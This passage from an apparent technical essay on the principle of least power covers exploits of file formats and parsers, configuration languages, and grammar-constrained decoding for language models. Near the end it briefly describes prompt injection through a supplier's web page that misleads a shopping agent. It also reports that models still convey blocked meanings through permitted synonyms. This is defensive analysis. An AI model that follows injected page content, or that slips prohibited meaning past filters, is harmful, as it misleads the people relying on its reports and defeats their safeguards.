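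Scanners can also miss attacks. Model files often wrap the pickle instructions in an archive, and the scanner may look for them in a different place from the software that loads the model. None of the three existing scanners that Qin and colleagues tried could process the files that exploited this mismatch. Sassaman and colleagues had predicted the difficulty in 2011, arguing that a monitor protects a program only if it reads the input exactly as that program does. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it had to imitate the pickle machine step by step to do so, whereas a safetensors file needs no such scanner.

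### FORCEDENTRY

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn's example of a secure language was a "bug-free" regular expression processor. Being bug-free matters because a language's limits protect people only if its interpreter does what the language specifies and nothing else.

In September 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, announced it had found an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone that worked without the owner clicking on anything. It named the attack FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. In December, Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero team explained how the attack worked.

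The attack arrived in a message as a file with the extension ".gif", which is used for simple animations. Apple's software ignored the name, recognised the contents as a PDF, and passed part of it to a decoder for JBIG2, a format from around 2000 for compressing black-and-white scans. JBIG2 has no scripting, but a file can tell the decoder to combine two blocks of pixels with a logical operation. AND makes a pixel black if it is black in both blocks, and XOR makes it black if it is black in exactly one.

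In a correct decoder, these operations affect only the picture. Apple's decoder added up sizes incorrectly and reserved too little memory, which let the attackers apply the same operations to memory outside the picture. A black-and-white pixel is a single bit, and computer processors are built from logical operations on bits. For example, XOR gives the last digit of the sum of two bits and AND gives the carry, so 1 + 1 = 10 in binary. The attackers used more than 70,000 of these operations to build a small computer inside the decoder, including a circuit that added 64-bit numbers, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

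So the weakness of the format gave no protection once its interpreter had an exploitable bug. This is an unusually literal example of the weird machine that Sassaman and colleagues described, and it fits their argument, since they expected such machines wherever software mishandles input. It also means that a format's place on the W3C's ladder does not show that files in it are safe to open.

### Slow regular expressions

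An interpreter can also cause harm by taking too long, even if its answer is right. A machine with a fixed number of states can match a regular expression by reading each character once, but many programming languages use *backtracking*, which tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, goes back and tries another.

Suppose a pattern matches one or more groups, each made of one or more *a*'s, followed by the end of the text. A text of 30 *a*'s followed by a *b* doesn't match. A simple backtracking interpreter tries every way of dividing the *a*'s into groups before it rejects the text. Each of the 29 gaps between the *a*'s either separates two groups or doesn't, so there are 2^29, or about 537 million, ways to divide them. Each additional *a* doubles that number. A machine with a fixed number of states rejects the same text after reading its 31 characters.

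Even milder cases can take down a large website. In 2016, the programming site Stack Overflow was offline for 34 minutes after someone submitted a post containing about 20,000 spaces in a row. The expression that trimmed spaces from the ends of lines started again from each space, so it took 20,000 + 19,999 + ... + 1 steps, or about 200 million. In 2019, one badly written expression in Cloudflare's own firewall used up the processing capacity of its servers around the world and made many of its customers' websites unavailable for about half an hour. Both outages were accidental, but an attacker who finds such an expression can cause one deliberately.

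The remedy has existed since 1968, when Ken Thompson published a way to follow all the possible matches at once. Google's RE2 library and the standard tools for Go and Rust work similarly, and their running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. They leave out some popular extensions, such as *backreferences*, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one. No known method handles backreferences quickly in every case. The rule of least power works fairly well here if people also apply it to the interpreter. The textbook language permits a fast interpreter, but programmers lost that advantage by using a more general interpreter.

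### The eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF language is weak only because a checker restricts it. eBPF runs small programs inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Administrators use it to filter network traffic and measure performance. A bad program in the kernel could read or overwrite anything on the machine, so the kernel checks each one with a *verifier* before running it.

The verifier is a static analysis tool. It follows the paths a program could take, tracks the range of values each variable might have, and rejects the program unless it can show that every path ends and every memory access is within bounds. For example, if a program reads entry *x* of a 16-entry table, the verifier must show that *x* is between 0 and 15.

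A mistake in the verifier's arithmetic can defeat this protection. If it calculates that *x* is at most 15 when *x* could be 10,000, it accepts a program that can read memory far outside the table. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in how the verifier tracked ranges to take full control of an Ubuntu computer from an ordinary account. In 2021, researchers found a similar error in the verifier's rules for AND, OR and XOR. By default, many versions of Linux now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. This is another use of least privilege, since it limits who can use the language and leaves the language unchanged.

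The verifier became harder to get right as eBPF gained features that programmers wanted, because each feature added cases for it to handle. Early eBPF programs could contain at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. In 2019 the kernel's developers raised the limit for privileged users and allowed loops that the verifier can show will end. The verifier has grown from about 2,000 lines of code to well over 10,000.

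### Smaller languages and smaller interpreters

Defenders of weak languages can reply that a smaller language needs a smaller interpreter, which has fewer places for bugs and is easier to check. Sassaman and colleagues advise making a parser no more powerful than its input language requires. FORCEDENTRY partly supports this argument. Apple's software only needed to show animations, but the file reached a decoder for scanned documents, and attackers could target more than 20 image formats in the same way. Apple later restricted the formats this part of the software would accept and moved GIF handling into a sandbox.

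The reply depends on the word "smaller", which doesn't mean "less able to compute". JBIG2 computes very little, but its decoder has to rebuild pages from dictionaries of letter shapes and handle several kinds of compression. Safetensors and JBIG2 would both sit near the bottom of the W3C's ladder, but safetensors is far easier to read correctly. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023, it found no flaw that would let a file run code. It did find that some checks were missing, which allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers added those checks.

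A designer can also make the interpreter safer without changing the language it reads. The core of the safetensors library is written in Rust, which prevents most errors like the one in Apple's decoder. A JBIG2 decoder written in Rust would probably have crashed instead of letting the attacker build a computer inside it. Where people can't replace an old format, rewriting or sandboxing its interpreter is often the practical choice.

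### The surge in recorded flaws

AI has made it much easier to find bugs in interpreters and all other software. Loupia, in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) for the French news site Clubic, reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with helping to find most of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives the exact count as 100,222, against 48,150 for 2025 in another organisation's records, and notes that many researchers and companies found the flaws. The count measures how many flaws were discovered, so it doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year.

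The number of exploited flaws has not risen as fast as the total, but attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, which was not a sharp rise. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's own figures, counts 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out what patches fix, so that they can attack anyone who hasn't installed them. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw, and attackers were using it within four days of its announcement.

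In the short run, this strengthens the case against relying on a weak format. Finding and exploiting the mistake in Apple's decoder took rare skill, but it is now much easier to search neglected decoders of old formats for similar mistakes, so a designer can no longer assume that nobody will try.

AI tools that make flaws easier to find also strengthen the argument for small interpreters, because they can bring a small interpreter close to "bug-free" long before a large one. As an invented example, suppose careful developers leave one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines of code. A 1,000-line parser for a simple format then has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a million-line browser engine contains about 100. If AI tools help the developers remove nine flaws out of ten, the parser's chance falls to 1%, but the engine still has about 10 flaws, any one of which could be enough for an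 attacker.

Removing a feature, such as lookups in a logging library, also saves companies the work of patching it. A company has to find, test and install each patch in every product that contains the faulty code, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

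Nobody seems to have sorted the 100,000 flaws by the power of the languages involved, so we can't tell how many a weaker language would have prevented. Even with better bug-finding, people still have to decide what a language should allow. Log4j's developers added the JNDI lookup on purpose. An AI reviewer in 2013 might have warned them, but they would still have had to decide whether logging a message should be able to make the program contact another computer.

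## Sufficiency: configuration languages and the requirements that outgrow them

Whether a language is suitable under the rule of least power depends on the purpose, which may change after people have chosen the language. Bill de hÓra (2005), who was following the W3C's drafting discussion, asked why he should obey the rule at all. Deliberately weak languages so often had "extra expressive power bolted on" later that he thought there could be an equally valid "Principle of Most Power". He noted that designers of domain-specific languages were divided, with some giving users a full language and hoping they could handle it, and others writing a less expressive one and hoping users wouldn't outgrow it.

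Languages do grow in this way. SQL became Turing-complete in 1999, eBPF gained loops in 2019 and CSS gained conditional expressions in 2025. Whether this counts against the rule depends on what the additions do to a language, and configuration languages are a good example to examine. A program's *configuration* is the set of values that people can change without changing its code, such as the address of its database. It usually starts as a short list, but according to Google's *Configuration Specifics*, a handbook chapter by the engineers who keep the company's services running, configuration changes tend to become the leading cause of outages over time.

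In about 1993 the programmer Philip Greenspun joked that every sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains a slow, buggy, informally specified version of half of Common Lisp, a large and flexible language. He called this his tenth rule, though he had no other rules. Applied to configuration, the joke implies that people who need loops and conditions will improvise them, and that the result will be worse than a language somebody designed.

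*The Configuration Complexity Clock* (Hadlow, 2012) describes a cycle with a similar moral, using the hours on a clock for its stages. At twelve o'clock, programmers write every value into the code of a small application. By two, they have moved some values into a file so that they don't have to release a new version whenever the VAT rate changes. By four or five, the file has groups within groups. At six, they replace it with a *rules engine*, software with its own screens for entering business rules, which only some of the developers can use. The rules engine can't express everything, so by nine they have written a domain-specific language. Changes written in this language need version control, testing and a release schedule, just as changes to the code did, so the programmers are back at twelve, "hard coding everything, except now in a much crappier language".

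Hadlow admitted that he had never seen an organisation go all the way round, though he had seen plenty reach five, six or seven o'clock. He suggested making releases quicker and leaving more values in the code. That works for a tax rate, which is the same everywhere until it changes. Graham Poulter pointed out in the comments that it works less well for values that differ between places at the same time, because programmers would have to maintain a separate version of the code for each place.

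Google's engineers describe from experience how configuration files turn into programming languages. Suppose a file describes a virtual machine, and someone adds the line "count: 3" to get three of them. That line is an instruction to repeat, not a property of any one machine, so whatever program reads the file is now an interpreter for a small programming language that nobody designed. In other systems, people add special notation to text values until what looks like plain text contains calculations on lists. Log4j's lookups were a language of this kind. The engineers found that improvised languages are more complex than designed ones and usually express less, and that few editors or checking tools support them.

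### One service in three environments

Most companies run several copies of a service: one where programmers try things out, one for testing, and one that customers use, called production. Suppose the shop sells in Norway and keeps the settings for each environment in YAML, a format that holds the same kinds of data as JSON but can show structure by indentation. The production file might contain:

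```yaml
database: production-db.shop.example
country: "no"
copies: 6
debug: false
```

"Copies" is the number of copies of the service that run at once, and "debug" shows detailed error messages, which customers shouldn't see. The test file sets copies to 2, the development file sets it to 1, and both turn debug on.

These files are easy to check. Anyone can open one and see what the service will use. A program can confirm that the number of copies is between 1 and 20, or list every difference between test and production. If an engineer changes a 6 to an 8, a reviewer sees exactly what will happen.

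But if the shop moves its databases to another domain, someone has to edit three files and may forget one, because the files don't record that the domain should be the same in all of them. This becomes serious at a larger scale. Kim (2026), in *Configuration Languages 2026*, imagines a company with 47 services in three environments and four regions, which makes 564 combinations that differ by perhaps 5%. Google's engineers call the work of keeping such copies consistent "replication toil", and say the differences that matter are hard to find among so many identical lines.

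Many teams next turn to text templates. The shop could replace its three files with this one, written for the template engine Jinja:

```
database: {{ env }}-db.shop.example
country: {{ country }}
copies: {{ copies }}
{% if env == "production" %}
debug: false
{% else %}
debug: true
{% endif %}
```

Jinja replaces each name in double braces with a value and keeps one of the two debug lines. The domain now appears once, so one edit changes it everywhere, and nobody has to remember to turn debug off in production.

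The template is no longer YAML, so a YAML parser rejects it. The shop can still check the generated files, which is easy with three environments. If the template had ten independent on/off settings, it could produce 2^10 = 1,024 different files, and checking the three in use would reveal little about the rest.

Jinja also treats the file as plain text and doesn't parse it as YAML. This template has no quotation marks around the country code, and many YAML readers interpret an unquoted *no* as "false", so the shop's country is now "false". The file is still well formed, and only a check that the country must be text would catch the mistake. A value that contains a line break could add a setting that isn't in the template, much as a customer's text can add commands in SQL injection. Google's engineers think highly of YAML for plain data and of template engines for web pages, but found the combination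 hard for people and tools to maintain and analyse.

The shop could instead use a language with functions. This version is in Jsonnet, which adds variables, functions and imports to JSON:

```
local settings(env, copies) = {
  database: env + '-db.shop.example',
  country: 'no',
  copies: copies,
  debug: env != 'production',
};
{
  'development.json': settings('development', 1),
  'test.json': settings('test', 2),
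  'production.json': settings('production', 6),
}
```

Running it produces three JSON files. Jsonnet builds the data first and adds the punctuation afterwards, so the country code stays text and the output is always well formed. Programmers can also test the function on its own, for example by checking that it turns debug off for production.

Jsonnet is Turing-complete, so people can write programs that never finish, such as `local f(x) = f(x + 1); f(0)`, an example from Google's engineers. In daily work, finding out where a value came from is probably a bigger problem. For example, `settings('production', 6) + { copies: 8 }` gives production 8 copies, although the function call contains a 6. A tool that adjusts the number of copies could change one number in a YAML file, but here it would have to work out which part of the program to edit. In the conference talk *Configuration Pinocchio*,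 Masella (2015) described the underlying conflict between terse configuration, which is easy to write, and explicit configuration, which is easy to read.

### Strong languages that output plain data

A designer who expects requirements to grow can start with a weak language and plan how to extend it without losing the properties that make it easy to check. Alternatively, people can write in a strong language that outputs only plain data, so the service never has to run the program. The shop's Jsonnet works this way, and every check that worked on the hand-written files also works on the generated ones.

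Using a powerful language to generate plain data follows the W3C's narrow rule about publishing but ignores its broad one. The published files contain no computation, so only the people who maintain the source have to deal with the powerful language.

The languages people use for configuration restrict different things:

| Language | What it leaves out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jsonnet | Effects outside the program | The same source files and inputs always give the same data |
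| Pkl | Access to files and networks that the operator has not allowed | Running other people's configuration is safer |
| Dhall | General recursion and arbitrary outside effects | Every program ends |
| Starlark | Recursion and "while" loops | Every program ends |
| CUE | Replacing a value that is already fixed | A fixed value found anywhere is the final one |
| CEL | Loops, except over an existing list or map | Software can estimate the highest possible cost in advance |

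Google's engineers recommend choosing an existing configuration language, such as Jsonnet or Dhall, even if it "seems too powerful for your needs". A team may need the extra features later, and until then a style guide can forbid them. This advice is close to de hÓra's Principle of Most Power, and it contradicts the broad version of the rule. But the engineers don't extend it to Python, Ruby or Lua, because they worry more about what a program can access than about what it can compute. Programs in those languages can reach the computer they run on, so the team needs a heavy sandbox to ensure that the same source always gives the same result.

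Apple's Pkl, released in 2024, emphasizes checking more. In Pkl the shop could write `copies: Int(isBetween(1, 20)) = 6`, and changing the 6 to 60 would stop the program with an error before it produced any output. The condition in brackets can be any test the programmer writes. This makes Pkl good at checking a particular value, but it also means that no tool can always determine which of two sets of conditions is stricter.

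Teams have to decide when to run configuration programs. If they store the generated JSON beside the Jsonnet source, a reviewer can confirm that a cleanup of the source didn't change the output, but the JSON may be too large to store or may contain passwords. Google usually generates the JSON when it builds a release. If a service runs the program itself, mistakes may appear only when the service is already serving customers. A service that accepts programs from strangers also needs limits on time and memory, even if the language guarantees that every program ends.

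*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a system in which engineers wrote Python programs that a tool called Configerator compiled into data, and thousands of engineers made thousands of changes a day. According to BestHub, which summarises the paper, 75% of the stored configurations came from such programs. Automated tools made about 89% of the changes to the rest, so engineers rarely edited raw files by hand. In a 2016 abstract for PyCon, a conference for Python programmers, Facebook engineers attributed the tool's rapid spread largely to its simplicity and Python's flexibility.

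Facebook made up for the power of the language with four safeguards. The compiler ran checks written by the developers, colleagues reviewed each change as they would review code, and automated tests ran in a sandbox if the change affected the website. Finally, the company tried the change on some of its live servers, which is called *canary testing*. A change might go first to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands, and Configerator withdrew it if, for example, people clicked on noticeably fewer links. The canary test took about ten minutes. Storing the change, fetching it and sending it to hundreds of thousands of servers then took another 14.5 seconds.

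A canary test can find mistakes that analyzing the file would miss, such as a correctly formatted address for a database that has stopped working. In a 2016 review that shares the paper's title, *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, a computer scientist argued that canary testing makes heavy advance checking somewhat unnecessary. The reviewer also doubted that ten minutes of testing would reveal slow problems, such as a program that gradually uses up memory.

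Eleven years after the paper, Meta still manages configuration in much the same way. In the company's podcast episode *Configurations* (2026), engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano said that people write configuration mostly in Python, which generates JSON that can reach every server in about five seconds. Some changes now roll out over a couple of hours. Romano described a configuration that crashed every machine it reached. Its author assumed that the failed test was a fluke and tried again, but a newer tool detected that both attempts had failed in the same way and prevented an outage. The hardest cases today are settings that a program reads only when it starts, because a canary test may finish before the program restarts.

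Facebook's experience shows that a very large company can generate its configuration with a general-purpose language for more than a decade. Nobody ran a weaker language alongside it for comparison, so we don't know whether one would have been worse. Facebook can also try a change on 20 of its hundreds of thousands of servers, which most companies can't do. A company with six servers therefore has more reason to want mistakes caught before anything runs.

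### Weak languages that are designed to grow

Dhall's creator announced the language on the blog Haskell for All (2016), in answer to people who objected to programs in configuration files. A Dhall file can contain functions and imports, but evaluating it always finishes and produces a plain value without functions or imports.

In *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), the same blogger conceded that guaranteeing that every program ends adds little safety by itself, since a short Dhall function can run for longer than the age of the universe. The guarantee helped mainly indirectly, because to provide it the designers had to remove general recursion, close the loopholes in the type system and forbid arbitrary effects on the outside world, all of which people who care about security want anyway. The blogger added that "not Turing-complete" had become shorthand for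 other demands. People who ask for it in configuration files usually mean that the files should not affect other systems, hide what they do or crash, and a Turing-complete language can meet all these demands.

This is a surprisingly weak defence of the guarantee from its designer. Jsonnet also forbids outside effects but is Turing-complete, so Dhall's ban on recursion adds only protection against accidental endless loops. The ban also restricts what users can write. In a Haskell forum discussion, *Config languages (and Dhall)*, one user complained that the bans on recursion and on comparing text severely limit the language, and recommended that tools accept only JSON and let people generate it however they like.

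Dhall's developers also extended the language in 2019, adding a shorter notation for records with default values, a way to turn a record into a list of names and values, and built-in operations for tasks that had been much too slow. None of these additions allowed general recursion, so Dhall programs were still guaranteed to terminate. Haskell for All also reports that the developers had stopped trying to replace plain formats for files of about ten lines, because users were better off without Dhall there.

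Starlark is a restricted version of Python that Google developed for its build tool, Bazel. It has functions and "for" loops, but a loop can only go through a finite list, which the program can't lengthen while the loop is running. It has no "while" loops, and a function can't call itself, even through another function. An engineer can therefore write a loop that handles development, test and production in turn, but not one that keeps trying something until it works. Starlark programs also can't read the clock or open arbitrary files, so Bazel can evaluate many build files at once, and the results should be the same next time.

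Because Starlark looks like Python, programmers can read it at once. Google's engineers found that very specialised languages have too few users to justify good tools or attract good explanations, a problem Starlark avoids. In the version written in Go, application developers can also add power explicitly, through options, off by default, that allow recursion and "while" loops.

CUE treats types, limits and values as the same kind of thing. In the shop's configuration, one file might contain `copies: int & >=1 & <=20` and another `copies: 6`. CUE combines the two, checks that 6 is within the limits, and gives the same result whichever file it reads first. If a third file contains `copies: 8`, CUE reports a conflict instead of replacing the 6. Someone who finds a fixed value in CUE therefore knows it is final, as CUE's documentation emphasises, whereas in Jsonnet a later line may override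 an earlier value.

CUE can also combine limits before anyone has chosen a value. Given "between 3 and 10" in one file and "between 5 and 20" in another, it produces "between 5 and 10". For the same reason, it can compare two versions of a schema and check whether the new one still allows everything the old one did, much as a solver compares Cedar policies. In exchange, users can't change values in a finished configuration unless its author marked them as defaults. If two files give different defaults for the same setting, the user has to supply an explicit value. CUE's developers also recommend doing complicated calculations in another program and merging in the results, so users may still need a more powerful language to generate data.

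CUE's design is a reaction to GCL, a configuration language that Google's engineers have used for many years. According to CUE's account of its history, one of GCL's creators wanted to combine constraints as CUE does, but the team chose something simpler. By the time this proved insufficient, it was too late to switch, so they added inheritance, which let one configuration copy another and override parts of it. Inheritance made GCL so complicated that the analysis tools they had planned were no longer feasible, and nobody built them.

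CUE's developers have an interest in telling the story this way, but it is a good example of the problem de hÓra complained about. GCL's early design was weak and couldn't be extended in the direction its users needed. Dhall also started out weak, but its developers could add features while keeping its guarantee. Someone who follows the rule of least power should therefore ask what users are likely to want next, and whether the language can provide it without losing the property that justified choosing it.

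### Estimating the cost of a rule in Kubernetes

Generating plain data in advance works only if the program's inputs are already known. Facebook's Gatekeeper system decides whether to show a new feature to each person who opens the site. Engineers can't list these decisions beforehand, so they combine ready-made conditions, such as "is an employee" or "is in this country", in a configuration that they can change at any time. They write each condition in PHP or C++. In 2014, hundreds of conditions were enough for tens of thousands of feature launches. The language for combining them stayed small because programmers could add a new condition whenever they needed one.

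Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers, has the same need. Developers can define new kinds of object, along with rules that decide which objects are valid. According to *KEP-2876*, the proposal for the current way of writing these rules, developers could already restrict individual fields, for instance by setting a minimum value for a number or a maximum length for a list. But they had to run a separate service to check a rule that involved two fields, such as "the minimum number of copies must not exceed the maximum".

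Kubernetes users can now write rules such as `self.minCopies <= self.maxCopies` in CEL, the Common Expression Language. Each CEL program is a single expression that gives one value. It runs inside the central server on which the whole system depends, so a slow rule could hold up everyone. Kubernetes therefore estimates the most computation each rule could need and rejects rules that could need too much. CEL's designers made this estimate possible by leaving out general loops (Google, 2023).

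For example, a developer might want every port number in a list to appear only once:

```
self.ports.all(p, self.ports.exists_one(q, q == p))
```

For each port *p*, this goes through the whole list and checks that exactly one entry *q* equals *p*, so a list of *n* ports takes *n* × *n* comparisons. Suppose each comparison, with the work around it, adds 5 units to the rule's estimated cost. The exact figure depends on the expression. Kubernetes accepts a rule if its estimated cost is at most 10 million units.

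- If the developer has declared that the list holds at most 100 ports, the highest cost is 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 units, and Kubernetes accepts the rule.
- If the developer has declared no maximum, Kubernetes has to assume the longest list that fits in a request of 3 megabytes, or about 1.5 million one-digit numbers. The estimate is then 1.5 million × 1.5 million × 5, or about 11 trillion units, which is more than a million times the limit.

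The developer could declare a maximum of up to 1,414, because 1,414 × 1,414 × 5 is just under 10 million. Kubernetes (2022) advises developers to set a maximum size for every list, map and piece of text.

Kubernetes also measures how much computation a rule uses while it runs. Its source code limits a single check to 1 million units, or roughly 0.1 seconds, and all the checks on one object to about 10 million, or 1 second. A list of 500 ports would take 500 × 500 × 5 = 1.25 million units, so the check would fail even if Kubernetes had accepted the rule with a declared maximum of 1,000 ports. These limits alone would protect the server. The estimate mainly helps the developer, who learns that a rule needs too much computation when defining it rather than when a customer's request fails.

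Because the estimate assumes the worst case, Kubernetes also rejects harmless rules. Speed (2024), an engineer at Red Hat, described in a conference talk fairly simple rules that Kubernetes had rejected with estimates of over 100 times the budget. In one case that Red Hat recorded, the estimator ignored the maximum length that developers had declared for fields that can hold either a number or text, so its estimates were far too high until somebody fixed the bug. Developers can usually get a rule accepted by declaring a size limit, which is much less work than rewriting the rule in a different language.

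### Terraform's own language and its alternatives

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud services, such as servers and databases, to match a written description. Before it changes anything, it can show the user a plan of what it will create, alter or delete. People usually write the description in HCL, HashiCorp's own configuration language, which has grown since Terraform's first release in 2014. It now has the "count" that Google's engineers warned about, in a more orderly form. A user can write

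```
count = var.environment == "production" ? 6 : 1
```

to get six servers in production and one elsewhere. A release in 2019 added expressions that build new lists from existing ones. HCL still has no open-ended loops, and users can't write their own functions in it. CUE's developers think that it lacks what large organisations need, though they are of course promoting a rival.

In July 2020 HashiCorp introduced the Cloud Development Kit for Terraform (CDKTF), which let users describe the same services in a general-purpose language such as TypeScript or Python instead. The user's program produced a JSON file that Terraform treated like any other description, so the user could still inspect the plan before approving it. HashiCorp's *CDK for Terraform* recommended the kit to people who preferred a procedural language or needed to build reusable components.

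The extra layer made more work for users. In an older version of the documentation, HashiCorp warned early users that they would sometimes still need HCL and would have to understand how their program generated the JSON. If the plan showed a mistake in one server, for example, the user had to work back from the JSON to the line of TypeScript that caused it.

HashiCorp stopped supporting Terraform CDK on 10 December 2025. In *The Future of Terraform CDK*, the company wrote that the kit "did not find product-market fit at scale" and advised users to move to HCL. This counts a little against Rickard, who expects general-purpose languages to win wherever the simplest formats are not enough (*Every Sufficiently Advanced Configuration Language is Wrong*). But a company can drop a product for many reasons, and some people clearly wanted this one, since volunteers continue it as CDK Terrain, with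 monthly releases, according to Thoughtworks' *CDK Terrain* (2026). Pulumi's *CDKTF is deprecated* invited the kit's users to switch to Pulumi's own product, which is built around general-purpose languages.

HCL, which outlasted CDKTF, has conditions, repetition and more than a hundred built-in functions. Terraform's users needed more power than a plain list of settings offers, as de hÓra would have expected, but most apparently didn't need a general-purpose language.

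## Limiting what a language model can write: grammars, schemas and types

Terraform rejects a file that breaks HCL's grammar, but only after someone has written it. Software that runs a language model can enforce a grammar while the model is writing, because the model only supplies probabilities for the next token and the software picks one. In *constrained decoding*, the software blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema at each step. Someone who wants a model to use a small language can therefore enforce that choice instead of asking for it in the prompt.

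### Masking one token at a time

Suppose the shop has an agent that reads suppliers' pages and reports whether a lamp is available. Other software acts on the report, so the shop permits only two answers, "in stock" and "sold out". For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The software then repeats these steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A parser works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer, given the text so far.
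3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is *masking*.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, picks a token at random according to them, and adds it to the text.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60% to "in", 30% to "sold" and 10% to "discontinued". The parser blocks "discontinued", and the software divides the other two probabilities by 90%, which gives about 67% for "in" and 33% for "sold". If the software picks "sold", the only permitted next token is "out".

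An ordinary parser is built to check finished text, so it has to be modified to check a program that the model is still writing. A model's tokens also don't line up with the symbols of a programming language. One token may contain half a number, or the end of a word and the bracket after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoding systems.

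The software also needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that this requirement excluded services such as OpenAI's, which did not reveal them. AI companies have since built JSON schema enforcement into their own services, as Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*.

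### How masking distorts whole answers

Suppose the model gives "transit" a 90% probability and "stock" a 10% probability after "in", and always writes "out" after "sold". The table compares masking with a slower method, which lets the model answer freely and discards every answer that isn't permitted.

| Answer | No constraint | Masking | Discarding invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| in transit | 54% | 0% | 0% |
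| sold out | 30% | 33% | 83% |
| discontinued | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| in stock | 6% | 67% | 17% |

Masking makes "in stock" the most likely answer, although the model originally gave it a probability of only 6%. "In" had a high probability mainly because "in transit" did. The parser accepts "in" because "in stock" is valid, then blocks "transit", which leaves "stock" as the only valid continuation.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. The software should multiply each token's probability by the chance that a valid ending follows it, then divide by the chance of a valid ending before the token is chosen. For "in", this gives 60% × 10% / 36%, or about 17%, which matches the last column. In a real language the calculation must cover every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes it as generally impractical.

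The distortion can appear even if the model has no preferences. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that permits 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model always gives 0 and 1 equal chances, each of the 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all answers start with 0 and 00000 is the only permitted string that does.

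Özgü and colleagues estimate the missing factor with a small extra model, which they train on 1,000 free answers for each grammar. It predicts the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state and the proposed token. On average, their method reduced a standard measure of the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of its level under masking, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. An earlier method that repeatedly samples answers was up to 20 times slower than masking.

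### What the grammar guarantees

A masked answer always has the right form if the model finishes it before reaching a time or length limit, but it may still be false. If the lamp is in transit, the shop's software receives "in stock" or "sold out" and acts on it. Without the mask, the software would probably have received "in transit" and failed to recognise it, and somebody might have noticed the problem.

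A context-free grammar also can't express some rules of form. For example, a file in the configuration format TOML can't define the same name twice. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had models write TOML. Even with a complete grammar, 6.6% of the files from Qwen-2.5-32B were invalid, apparently because of repeated names.

A grammar prevents a harmful action only if the language it describes can't express that action. For example, a grammar for read-only SQL queries rules out "DROP TABLE prices", which a grammar for all of SQL would permit. This protection holds even if the model follows a prompt injection, because the supplier's page can't influence the software that applies the mask. The page can still cause the model to answer "in stock" when the lamp is sold out. If the grammar permits a general-purpose language, the shop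 also has to limit what the program can access when it runs.

Blocking words doesn't necessarily block their meaning. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and permitted only ten substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The models still gave the right judgement for 76% to 86% of the reviews, compared with 82% to 95% with the normal labels. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering prohibited content, but it also means that a message someone wanted to block can get through if the permitted language has other words for it.

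### Adding types to the grammar

A program can follow the grammar of its language and still fail to compile. Mündler and colleagues tested six models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type checker. They found that 94% of compilation errors were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text. The other 6% were grammar errors.

In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs text. The grammar allows the model to continue with `, 10)`, which is what the model CodeLlama 34B did, and the program then fails to compile. The type checker that Mündler and colleagues built prevents this as follows:

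1. It records from the earlier code that `num` is a number.
2. It finds that `parseInt` requires text at this position.
3. It searches for operations that lead from a number to text, and finds `.toString()`.
4. It blocks `, 10)` and permits `.toString()`.

The software picks a token, checks it, and picks another only if the first fails, because checking every token in the vocabulary this way would be too slow. With the smallest model, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time.

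The method reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on one set of programming problems and by 56.0% on another. Perfect enforcement of the grammar alone would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose much less. For the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on the first set. On average across the models, writing a program took 39% longer on the first set and 52% longer on the second.

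These figures depend on how Mündler and colleagues applied the method. Their checker supports only part of TypeScript, so they let each model write freely first and used the checker only when regenerating programs that had failed to compile. Biagiola and colleagues applied the same checker to every program, and the models solved fewer problems than they did without it in almost every comparison. Qwen2.5 32B's score on the first set fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

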